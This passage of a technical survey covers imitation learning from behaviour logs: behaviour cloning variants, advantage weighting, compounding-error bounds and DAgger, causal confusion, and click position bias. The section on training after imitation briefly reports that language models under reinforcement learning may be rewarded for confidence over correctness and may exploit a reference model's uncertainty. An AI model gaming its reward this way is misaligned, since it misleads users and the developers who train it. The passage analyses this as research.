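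The method relies on the language model to judge which motives are plausible and which habits are harmful. When that judgement is wrong, the program may correct something that is not a mistake. One participant's results described cooking with friends as being in tension with his research, and implied that this was a problem. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was a problem. Another participant said that some of her results were skewed because the program had observed her only during spring break.

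*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) instead uses people's quirks as clues to their goals. Suppose someone usually walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although a route that starts east is just as short. If they set off east today, they are probably going to work. A program built on the assumption that people take any shortest route would give both destinations the same probability. GRAIL trains a separate model to imitate how people pursue each goal, quirks included, and then checks which model best matches the steps observed so far.

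Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on simulated walkers that made needless turns. With six possible goals and 30% of the route visible, the version of GRAIL that used behaviour cloning scored 0.84 out of 1 for recognising the goal, while a method that learned the best route to each goal scored 0.57. With two goals and 10% of the route visible, GRAIL had no advantage, scoring 0.80 against the other method's 0.83. GRAIL also needs past examples labelled with the person's goal, which most click logs lack. It can pick the wrong goal if the habits in those examples don't match those of the person being observed.

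### Treating nearby actions as what a teacher meant

A person teaching a robot may know exactly what to do but push the joystick slightly too far. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) therefore treat any action within a distance Δ of the recorded one as an action the teacher may have meant. The robot uses these possible actions to find a simple policy that fits the whole log.

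For each recorded action, the loss works out as

H + log(1/P),

where P is the total probability that the policy gives to actions within the distance Δ, and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices among them. The loss is low when the policy confidently picks one action close to what the teacher did. If Δ is zero, only the recorded action counts, H is zero, and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

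Suppose three teachers in almost the same position steer by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. With a tolerance Δ of 0.25, a steering value of 0.4 is close enough to all three. The robot can learn to steer by 0.4, which no teacher chose, whereas ordinary cloning would also fit the spread in the teachers' choices.

Sagheb and Losey had 20 people use a joystick to make a robot arm hit an air hockey puck, and recorded two minutes of play from each. They trained robots on samples of 200 to 3,200 recorded steps, or 10 to 160 seconds of play, and trained and tested 50 policies with each of four methods. The new method produced more hits on average than ordinary cloning and two methods designed for imperfect teachers (p < 0.001 in each comparison), and it took less time per hit. It also moved the arm a shorter distance per hit than two of the other methods. The third matched it on distance, but only because its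 robots stayed near their starting position and often missed the puck.

The method assumes all the teachers are trying to show the same behaviour and that their mistakes fall close to it. If some teachers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot will probably learn only one route. If the teachers have different goals, it may learn one goal and ignore the rest. Setting Δ much larger than the teachers' errors can make the policy too simple for the task, so that the robot performs worse than it would with ordinary cloning.

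Shared mistakes are another difficulty. If every teacher steers 0.3 too far to the right, the acceptable actions all shift to the right, and the log contains nothing to correct the shift. The artificial errors in Sagheb and Losey's simulations were equally likely to go in either direction, so the simulations show that the method can handle random error but don't test it on systematic error. The method also needs a meaningful measure of distance between actions, which position on a web page may not provide, because two adjacent buttons can do opposite things.

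### Weighting actions by their results

If the log records how things turned out, the program can learn more from actions that went well, without guessing what anyone meant. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) does this with ordinary supervised learning. It first estimates each action's advantage, A, which is how much better the result was than the average result in that situation. It then fits a policy with the smallest

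weighted loss = Σ exp(A/β) log(1/π(a | x)).

The designer chooses β. A very large β makes every weight close to 1, which gives ordinary behaviour cloning, as *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval* (2024) points out. A small β gives most of the weight to the actions with the best results.

Suppose 100 shoppers choose between two kettles. Eighty buy the first and 40% of them keep it, while twenty buy the second and 90% of them keep it. If keeping a kettle counts as 1 and returning it as 0, the average result is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. Relative to this average, the first kettle has an advantage of −0.1 and the second an advantage of 0.4. With a β of 0.2, each purchase of the first kettle has a weight of exp(−0.1/0.2) = 0.61, and each purchase of the second has a weight of exp(0.4/0.2) = 7.39. The 80 purchases then count as 48.5 and the 20 purchases as 147.8, so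 the new policy chooses the second kettle 75% of the time.

| β | First kettle | Second kettle |
|---|---|---|
| very large (behaviour cloning) | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 97% |

Sharpening the cloned policy would have made the mistake more frequent. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first kettle's share from 80% to 94%, because sharpening makes the most common choice more likely, whether or not it turned out well. Weighting by results can correct a mistake that most people make, provided that a few people in the log avoided it. If nobody had bought the second kettle, the log would have contained no purchases of it to weight.

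This approach assumes that the recorded results show which actions were right, instead of assuming that the demonstrator was right. Those results can mislead. The twenty shoppers may have kept the second kettle because they knew more about kettles and chose one that suited them, in which case other shoppers might return it. A company can reduce this problem by showing products at random and recording the probability of showing each one. It can then correct for products it rarely showed by dividing each result by that probability. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) warns that companies often lack these probabilities, and that very small ones make the estimates unreliable. For example, if the system had a 1% chance of showing a product, a single sale counts as a hundred. The paper recommends weighting recorded actions by their rewards and keeping the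 new policy close to the old one.

In tasks with many steps, an action's result also depends on what the person did next. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) explains that the advantage measures the result of taking an action and then following the logged policy. In chess, a good sacrifice may therefore look like a mistake in a log of beginners' games, because beginners rarely know how to follow it up. The original method can correct this by collecting new data with its improved policy and re-estimating the advantages, but a program with only an old log cannot.

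Many logs do not record the results of people's actions. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) notes that it is hard to learn how much better one action is than another without rewards or the chance to act. Its method trains a program to judge which of two actions is better, and adds random actions for comparison. The method needs some demonstrations that the designer already trusts as expert, so it still assumes that the demonstrator was right for part of the data.

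### Training on outcomes after imitation

A program can escape the limits of a log by acting for itself. It first copies people to gain some competence, then tries actions and learns from the results. This trial-and-error learning is called reinforcement learning. *AWAC* starts from recorded behaviour, which may be poor, and continues with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of weighted cloning throughout. The paper reports that earlier methods had exceptional difficulty continuing to improve after starting from poor data.

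Developers of language models follow the same order. After pretraining, which copies human text, they usually train the model on selected examples of good answers and finish with reinforcement learning. In a common version for mathematics and programming, the model writes several answers to a problem and an automatic checker scores each one. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

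Training on outcomes can teach the model methods that are rare in human writing or missing from it. The copying stage still matters, because the model can be rewarded only for answers it sometimes produces. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct solution, it will almost never find that solution in eight attempts. Training on outcomes can also make the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

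This approach assumes that the score measures what the developers want. That is nearly true for mathematics problems with known answers, although a model can reach the right answer by faulty steps. Advice and essays often have no automatic checker, so developers use people's judgements of which answer is better, or train another model to predict those judgements. If people prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the training rewards confidence. Penalising the model for moving too far from the original imitator gives only partial protection. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that a model can exploit the imitator's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations.

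A badly chosen score can also bring back the problem that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. If the smart pantry is scored on how much food is eaten, reinforcement learning will find even better ways to get owners to eat Doritos. A better score would be whether owners are still glad to have the pantry after six months, but that takes longer to measure and provides far less data than the amount eaten.

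## Do small prediction errors stay small over a long task?

A model fitted to a log may predict 99% of the actions in new sessions correctly and still fail when it has to complete a whole session alone. Every situation in its training data followed from something a person did, so, unlike a model that learns by trial and error, it isn't trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. Researchers call this problem compounding error. Their estimates of how the error grows with the length of the task range from no growth to exponential growth, mostly because they make different assumptions about the task, the actions and the model.

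### From one wrong action to the next

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The program learned from screen images paired with a human player's steering, and chose a steering value five times a second. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Errors build up as follows:

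1. The program steers slightly wrong in a position that the log covers well.
2. The kart drifts to a part of the track where the player never drove.
3. The log contains no example of steering back from there, so the program has to extrapolate from positions that are not very similar, and is more likely to be wrong.
4. The next error takes the kart further from anything in the log, until it falls.

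Training on more of the player's laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, so extra ones added little information about how to recover from a mistake.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because the log contained no example of getting unstuck.

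### A 1% error over 100 steps

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. If it loses one step per mistake, it loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

If a mistake is permanent, the model loses that step and all the later ones. The chance that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of good steps is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 62.8,

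and the model loses about 37. About 37% of runs contain no mistake at all, and the others lose 59 steps on average.

Ross and colleagues cite a case in between, in which the model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. A mistake there makes all the later predictions wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it. The table shows the average number of steps lost in each case:

| Steps in the task | Mistakes are permanent | A second mistake reverses the first | Each mistake costs one step |
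|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 476 | 10 |

All three models are equally accurate in the situations the demonstrator encountered, so a test on logged sessions cannot show a difference between them. They differ in what happens in the task after a mistake.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful "null model" and not a confirmed law. It concludes that runs tend to either go fine or go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what sends a run badly off course.

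### The quadratic bound and how DAgger avoids it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let ε be the average chance per step that the model chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

model's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + H²ε.

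The chance of departing from the demonstrator at some point in the task is at most Hε, and a departure can lose at most H steps, so the expected loss is at most H²ε. With a 1% error over 100 steps, this limit is 100, which is the entire task. In the example, only 37 steps are lost to permanent mistakes because many of them happen late. But some tasks do have losses that grow with the square of H, so no general limit based on ε and H alone can grow more slowly.

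DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It works like this:

1. Train a model on the demonstrator's sessions.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

The limit on the extra loss becomes roughly uHε, where ε is now the error in situations the model itself reaches. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, so the limit grows in proportion to H. If nobody can repair the mistake, u can be as large as H, and the limit is quadratic in H again.

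With one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of DAgger and never fell off after fifteen. With an older method from Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds. DAgger helped much less on a handwriting task, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier guesses, so a wrong guess had little effect on the next one.

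A fixed log rules out step 3, because nobody can ask a shopper from last year's log what they would have clicked on a page they never opened. A simulator can make up for some of the missing help. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that repeatedly replays the demonstrator's recorded actions in a simulator to better estimate which situations the demonstrator tends to reach. With n recorded sessions, this reduces the worst-case loss from on the order of H²/n to H^1.5/n. But a click log does not come with a simulator that can show what each site would have displayed next.

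### Counting whole sessions

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra revised the long-held view that the quadratic bound was unavoidable when learning from a log alone. They considered complete sessions instead of single steps. Since the log loss depends on the probability of the whole log, minimising it makes the model's complete sessions resemble the demonstrator's.

They measure the resemblance with the squared Hellinger distance, D². If p and q are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the model give to a session, D² is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible sessions. It is 0 when the two behave identically and 2 when they have no session in common. For n logged sessions and a set Π of |Π| candidate policies, Rohatgi and colleagues state the result as

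D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps, H, does not appear.

If the demonstrator is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, the model's chance of departing from their behaviour at least once in a session is at most D². A departure affects at most H steps, so the expected loss is on the order of H log|Π|/n, which grows in proportion to H rather than H².

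If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the limit on the loss depends on D instead of D² and is of the order of H√(log|Π|/n). With a million candidate policies, 10,000 sessions of 100 steps and a δ of 1%, D² is at most 0.0037. The model then loses at most 0.4 steps per session relative to a deterministic demonstrator, but the limit for a random one is about 6 steps. Halving the 6-step limit takes four times as many sessions. Cao and Xie (2026) note in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that Foster and colleagues also proved that this slower rate is unavoidable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal. Most people in logs are both inconsistent and suboptimal, so the weaker guarantee is usually the one that applies.

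This does not contradict the 37 lost steps. A model with an independent 1% error at each step departs from the demonstrator in 63% of 100-step sessions, so its D² is large. Under the assumptions of the theorem, more sessions would reduce that share, and the number needed would not rise with the length of the task. Those assumptions are demanding:

- **The candidates include the demonstrator's own policy.** Researchers call this realizability. It is the assumption that logs of human behaviour are most likely to break.
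- **The model uses the same parameters at every step.** If it has a separate rule for each step, chosen from K options, then log|Π| = H log K and the H² returns. Swamy and colleagues describe tasks of this kind on which behaviour cloning does have a loss of order H²/n.
- **Training finds the policy with the lowest log loss.** The guarantee does not carry over to other common losses, such as squared error.
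- **The sessions are independent.** They must also come from a single policy, and the environment must react to the model as it did to the person.
- **Each step costs at most 1.** If the total for a session is at most 1 instead, as when all that matters is whether the customer ends up with the right item, the remaining factor of H disappears too.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, for deterministic demonstrators, querying the demonstrator interactively, as DAgger does, cannot improve on training with log loss without further assumptions about the candidate policies. DAgger's apparent advantage in the kart experiment does not contradict this, because the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. The kart's controller was a linear function of the pixel colours, which probably could not represent a human driver, and Ross and colleagues fitted it by squared error rather than log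 loss.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on an Atari game, using tasks of different lengths. With total reward scaled to the same range, longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and demonstrator. However, the demonstrators were trained programs, whose behaviour a neural network can represent more easily than a person's.

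### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

A person shopping online may remember a price from another site or a conversation with a friend. A model that sees only the current page has no policy that reacts to these things, however much data it gets. Small models trained on very varied text have a similar problem. The sensible aim is then to do nearly as well as the best available candidate, and Rohatgi and colleagues write this as

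model's D² ≤ C × best candidate's D² + a term that shrinks as the log grows.

The approximation factor C measures how much training magnifies an error that no candidate could avoid. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, C grows at least in proportion to the task length H for every method that builds its policy one step at a time, even with unlimited data. When the model has separate parameters for each step, these methods include any that minimises a sum of losses over the steps, as next-token prediction does.

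The tasks in that proof are extreme. The best candidate's D² is 2⁻ᴴ, which is less than 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. The proof's models also share no parameters between steps, whereas language models do.

A more realistic example comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. With 100 steps, it works out as follows. In 99% of sessions, a person chooses between left and right at random at every step. In the other 1%, they always choose right. The model can tell the two kinds of session apart, but it has a single parameter, θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and affects both:

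| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "right" in a common session | 50% | 52.5% |
| Chance of "right" in a rare session | 50% | 73.1% |
| Log loss of a common session | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Log loss of a rare session | 69.3 | 31.3 |
| D² over all sessions | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Setting θ to 0 reproduces 99% of sessions perfectly, but the log loss of the rare sessions adds up over 100 steps. Raising θ to 1 cuts the loss of each rare session by 38, or 0.38 averaged over all sessions, and adds only about 0.12 to the loss of each common one, so training sets θ to 1. The model is now slightly wrong in every common session, and its chance of producing the 100 "rights" in a row that a rare session needs is still less than one in a trillion. D² is four times as large as it needed to be, and about 300 times as large if sessions have 10,000 steps and one in 10,000 is rare.

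The harm here comes from a loss function that gives great weight to rare sessions the model cannot fit. Errors do not build up from step to step, because the person's choice at each step does not depend on the previous ones. Collecting answers about new situations would not fix the problem, since the model already has all the data it could use.

Some methods reduce this amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a technique called the ρ-estimator, which compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole sessions, keeps C constant however long the task is. It requires searching for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models. For models that choose between two options using a weighted sum of known features, Jiang and colleagues found a fast method whose factor grows only with the square root of H. They also proved that no fast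 method that returns a model of this type can do better in general, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. For 10,000 steps, √H is 100, which is much smaller than a factor of 10,000 but still leaves some amplification.

The answer also depends on the measure of error. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) obtains a constant factor by measuring error with the KL divergence over whole sessions. But even the best candidate can score badly by that measure, which makes a guarantee of being close to it less useful. In the left-and-right example, the KL divergence is at least 0.31 for every value of θ and every task length, while the best D² shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

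### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Clicks, chess moves and words come from a fixed list, so a model can match them exactly. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the model will almost never match the demonstrator's exactly. It makes a tiny error at almost every step, and the outcome depends on whether the task shrinks or enlarges these errors.

If the model adds an error of 0.001 at each step, and each step shrinks the existing deviation by 10%, the total deviation never exceeds 0.01. If each step enlarges the deviation by 10% instead, a single error of 0.001 grows to about 13.8 after 100 steps.

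The theorem of Foster and colleagues guarantees little when actions are continuous, because the Hellinger distance treats steering by 0.5001 instead of 0.5 as complete disagreement. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow exponentially with the task length H, even when the task itself shrinks deviations and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. The result applies to any smooth, deterministic imitator, whatever algorithm produced it.

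The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections keep their own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the log is too small to tell which system the imitator is in. Any corrections the imitator learns will destabilise one of the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. In a simulation of such a system, a policy that did nothing was worse at first but eventually had smaller errors than all the learned policies.

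When the task itself enlarges deviations, no method that learns only from the demonstrator's sessions can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. This worst case need not be typical. Foster and colleagues saw no exponential growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common habits of robot builders prevent exponential growth:

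- **Action chunking.** The robot chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking its position in between. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that fewer decisions make the task effectively shorter. Zhang and colleagues add that chunking keeps the model's own corrections from destabilising the robot. This works if the task shrinks deviations by itself.
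- **Adding noise to demonstrations.** Someone disturbs the demonstrator's actions slightly during recording, so the log shows how the demonstrator recovers. This also works on some tasks that would enlarge deviations if nobody corrected them, provided that the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. Unlike DAgger, it does not need repeated questions.

Nobody can add noise to a session after it has been logged. But people make mistakes anyway, and a model may learn more about recovery from a log that shows them making and correcting mistakes than from a flawless one. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result: plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem of growing errors if the demonstrator's sessions are spread out enough. Random human errors could therefore be useful training data, as long as the log also shows what people did next.

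Another approach divides the range of a continuous action into bins, so that the model picks from a list and can use the log loss. Cao and Xie show that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with H, if the task shrinks deviations and the policy does not change abruptly between similar situations. More data cannot remove the rounding error, because the model is trained only on the rounded actions.

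### A perfect copy of a flawed demonstrator

These theorems limit how far the model can fall behind the demonstrator. A demonstrator with a 1% chance of making a permanent mistake at each of 100 steps loses 37 steps on average. A perfect copy, with a distance of zero, satisfies every bound above and also loses 37 steps on average. DAgger would not help, because the demonstrator would answer its questions with the same habits. If the mistakes are systematic, each round of questions adds more examples of them.

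The bounds take this form because a log of actions contains no rewards. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that the guarantee must therefore hold for every possible reward, including one that favours the demonstrator's mistakes. Any departure from the demonstrator's actions counts against the model, even if it corrects an error.

That standard suits a simulated customer, but for a shopping assistant it guarantees only that the assistant will not be much worse than the people it copied. The guarantee also covers only a model that samples from its fitted probabilities. A developer who sharpens those probabilities is deliberately moving the model away from the demonstrator, so the guarantee no longer applies.

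## What the log leaves out: causes, beliefs and aims

A longer log gives a better estimate of how often people take each action in each recorded situation. It does not show which part of the situation they reacted to, what unrecorded information they had, which options they would have clicked if they had seen them, or what they wanted. These gaps do little harm when a model only predicts people who keep doing the same things under the same conditions, but they matter when conditions change or when the model starts to act for someone.

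### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies a person's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same drives, one from images that show the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but the network trained with the dashboard visible drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

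An invented example shows why training favours this rule. Suppose a log contains 10,000 video frames, the driver brakes 50 times for 40 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it predicts 99% of frames correctly. A rule that looks for pedestrians and traffic might predict 97% correctly, because some pedestrians and vehicles are hard to spot. But a car that follows the light rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on. Logging ten times as much driving would not change either percentage.

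De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, this input was a small number in the corner of the screen. A comparison model learned from the same demonstrations without it. Both models predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly in sessions they had not trained on. With enough demonstrations, the comparison model approached the demonstrator's score, while the model with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved the model's predictions of the demonstrator's actions but made it play worse.

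They also cite another team's driving experiment in the game GTA V. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted logged driving better than one that did not. But when it drove, it went only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied widely.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out by experiment which inputs matter:

1. Train one network on the log while hiding a random selection of its inputs each time. The network can then act on any subset of them.
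2. Let it attempt the task with different subsets, and record the total score of each attempt.
3. Estimate how much each input adds to the score or takes away from it, and try the promising subsets more often.
4. Keep the subset with the best estimated score.

On the two control tasks, this procedure correctly discarded the previous action after a few tens of attempts. The team also tried asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets disagreed most. This reached similar scores with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one control task and tens of thousands on the other, but it did not help on the Atari games. The procedure also needs inputs that correspond to separate things in the world, so another network must first separate a camera image into such inputs.

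Both versions add something that a fixed log lacks, either a chance to act or a person to ask. A developer who already knows which input is misleading needs neither. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a purely offline method for the case where the misleading input is the previous action.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply that the failure in these experiments is ordinary distribution shift rather than a problem about causes, because the model sees everything that the demonstrator reacted to. A flexible enough model with unlimited data on every combination of inputs would learn to ignore the light. They also found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the standard test tasks of the time, which they considered too easy to reveal the problem.

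Their argument is sound, but the condition about combinations is hard to meet. A careful driver never continues towards a pedestrian for two seconds with the brake light off, so the model can't learn what to do then from more hours of careful driving. Spencer and colleagues suggest using a simulator to find the situations the model reaches and adjusting its training to match. They prove that this keeps the loss proportional to the length of the task, provided the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every situation the model reaches.

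The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the log usually stayed stopped, and robots that base their actions on the camera angle and ignore instructions. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The paper also describes a robot component that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its own input, and no amount of data would remove this shortcut.

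Asking a model about causes is a poor test for the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark on which driving models' accuracy at answering questions about causes did not correlate with their accuracy at predicting a car's path.

### What the doctor knew and the record omits

Logs sometimes omit what a person was reacting to. For example, seriously ill patients may tell their doctor that they want comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the illness. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that a program trained on records that omit these requests may learn to withdraw treatment from other patients.

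In the following invented example, a doctor treats everyone who wants treatment and nobody who has asked for comfort care. The record contains the severity of the illness but not the bedside conversation. The last two columns show the average number of these patients a clone would treat if it sampled from its fitted probabilities, and the number it would treat if it always took the most probable action.

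| Severity (recorded) | Patient's wish (not recorded) | Patients | Doctor treats | Clone treats, sampling | Clone treats, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Treatment | 90 | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Moderate | Comfort care | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Severe | Treatment | 40 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Severe | Comfort care | 60 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The doctor doesn't use severity to decide whom to treat, but treated 90% of the moderate cases and 40% of the severe ones, so the clone learns to treat severe cases less often. If it samples its actions, it fails on average to treat 24 of the 40 severely ill patients who wanted treatment. If it always takes the most probable action, it treats none of them. More records of the same kind would only make its estimates of these two rates more precise.

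Recorded results do not fill this gap either. If treatment prolongs life, a program that learns from survival will favour treating everyone, including the 70 patients who declined. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of treatment policies learned from the records of 129,000 stroke patients, notes that audits have raised doubts about whether the survival gains reported for earlier such policies reflect a real benefit of treatment.

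A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both an action and its outcome. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example from drones that film traffic from above. A driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the light isn't visible from above. In their simplified version, the driver always makes the right choice and scores 1. The tail light is equally likely to be on or off in every situation the drone records, so the driver appears to choose at random, accelerating half the time. A clone that reproduces this behaviour perfectly does choose at random, so it scores 0.5.

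Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when a causal diagram is enough to guarantee that an imitator can match the demonstrator's results. The diagram has to show that, once some set of recorded facts is held fixed, the only link between the person's choice and the result is the effect of the choice itself. If the tail light influenced the driver but made no difference to whether accelerating was a good idea, cloning would work. The diagram has to come from someone who knows the task, because the log does not show which facts it is missing.

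Such a diagram can also show which recorded facts to ignore. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a four-legged robot with a compass in a maze. Wind disturbs the compass and also affects the demonstrator's turns, so the two seem related in the log. When the wind changes, a robot that has learned to follow the compass steers into walls. Methods that used every recorded input almost never succeeded.

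Behaviour cloning without the misleading inputs reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium-sized maze and 71.2% in a large one. With a humanoid robot that needed more than 1,000 steps, it reached only 30.8%, because small errors accumulated. Two new methods by Tagor and colleagues averaged 90% across their tasks, but they also let the robot learn from its own attempts, which is impossible with a fixed log.

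An imitator can sometimes do well without seeing everything the expert saw. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested imitation in a simulated recommender system, using 100 sessions from an expert who could see facts about the users that the imitator could not. The imitator achieved the best possible score when these hidden facts had the same distribution as in the log, but its score fell as the distribution moved away from the log's.

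If the log includes outcomes, researchers can test whether the experts knew something that the record omits. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, do it as follows:

1. Match patients into pairs with almost identical records.
2. In each pair, swap the two decisions with a probability of one half, so that some patients get the decision made for their partner.
3. Measure how well the decisions now fit what the patients turned out to need.
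4. Repeat the random swaps many times, and compare the results with the fit of the real decisions.

If the doctors relied only on the record, their real decisions should fit no better than the swapped ones. If the real decisions fit better than 990 of 1,000 swapped versions, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors' admission decisions contained useful information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A model trained to imitate those doctors could therefore copy their mistakes but lose the knowledge that partly made up for them. The test can detect that information is missing, but it can't identify that information.

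Differences between hospitals partly solve this problem. *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, a study of cancer teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found that hospitals prefer different treatments for identical patients. If two hospitals receive similar patients but favour different treatments, a researcher can compare their results without knowing everything the doctors saw. The comparison fails if the hospitals differ in other ways that affect recovery, such as the quality of nursing. Like the swapping test, the comparison needs recorded outcomes, so it can help show which treatment is better but not what an individual doctor was thinking.

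### Clicks on what people happened to see

A click log records choices among the things people noticed. If someone never scrolled down to the fifth product, their visit looks the same in the log as if they had seen the product and disliked it. Items near the top get extra clicks partly because more people notice them.

The earlier correction for products that a shop rarely shows also works for products that visitors rarely notice. It assumes that

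chance of a click = chance of being seen × chance of a click once seen.

It then gives each click a weight of 1/(chance of being seen). Suppose a shop shows item A at the top of a page and item B in fifth place, to 1,000 visitors:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being seen | 90% | 20% |
| Clicks | 180 | 80 |
| Weight of each click | 1.11 | 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 200 | 400 |

Only about 200 visitors saw item B, and 80 of them clicked on it. If everyone had seen both items, about 400 people would have clicked on B and 200 on A. A model fitted to the raw clicks would recommend A.

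The ordinary log doesn't record how likely an item is to be seen, so that information has to come from elsewhere. For search engines, it came from eye-tracking. The shop can also move item A from first to fifth place for a random group of visitors, a change that has nothing to do with how good the items are. If A then gets 40 clicks per 1,000 visitors instead of 180, people look at the top place 4.5 times as often as the fifth, and that ratio is enough to compare the items.

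The correction cannot help an item that nobody saw, and it is unreliable for items that few people saw. With a 20% chance of being seen, item B's estimate of 400 typically varies by about 40 through luck. With a 1% chance, it would vary by about 200. The estimate will also be wrong if the assumed chance of being seen is wrong. If visitors really saw item B 40% of the time, its estimate should be 200, the same as item A's.

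The formula can be wrong too. It assumes that people who look at the fifth item have the same tastes as everyone else, but they may have scrolled that far because they disliked the first four. It also assumes that position affects only whether people see an item. If people trust the shop to put the best product first, they will be more likely to click on the top item even when they have seen the others.

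A simulated customer needs no correction for position as long as the page stays the same, because real customers do click more on items at the top. A developer who wants to test a new layout or recommend products has to separate the effect of an item's position from its appeal. This is especially important if the recommendations determine what the next log will contain.

### Why behaviour does not reveal aims

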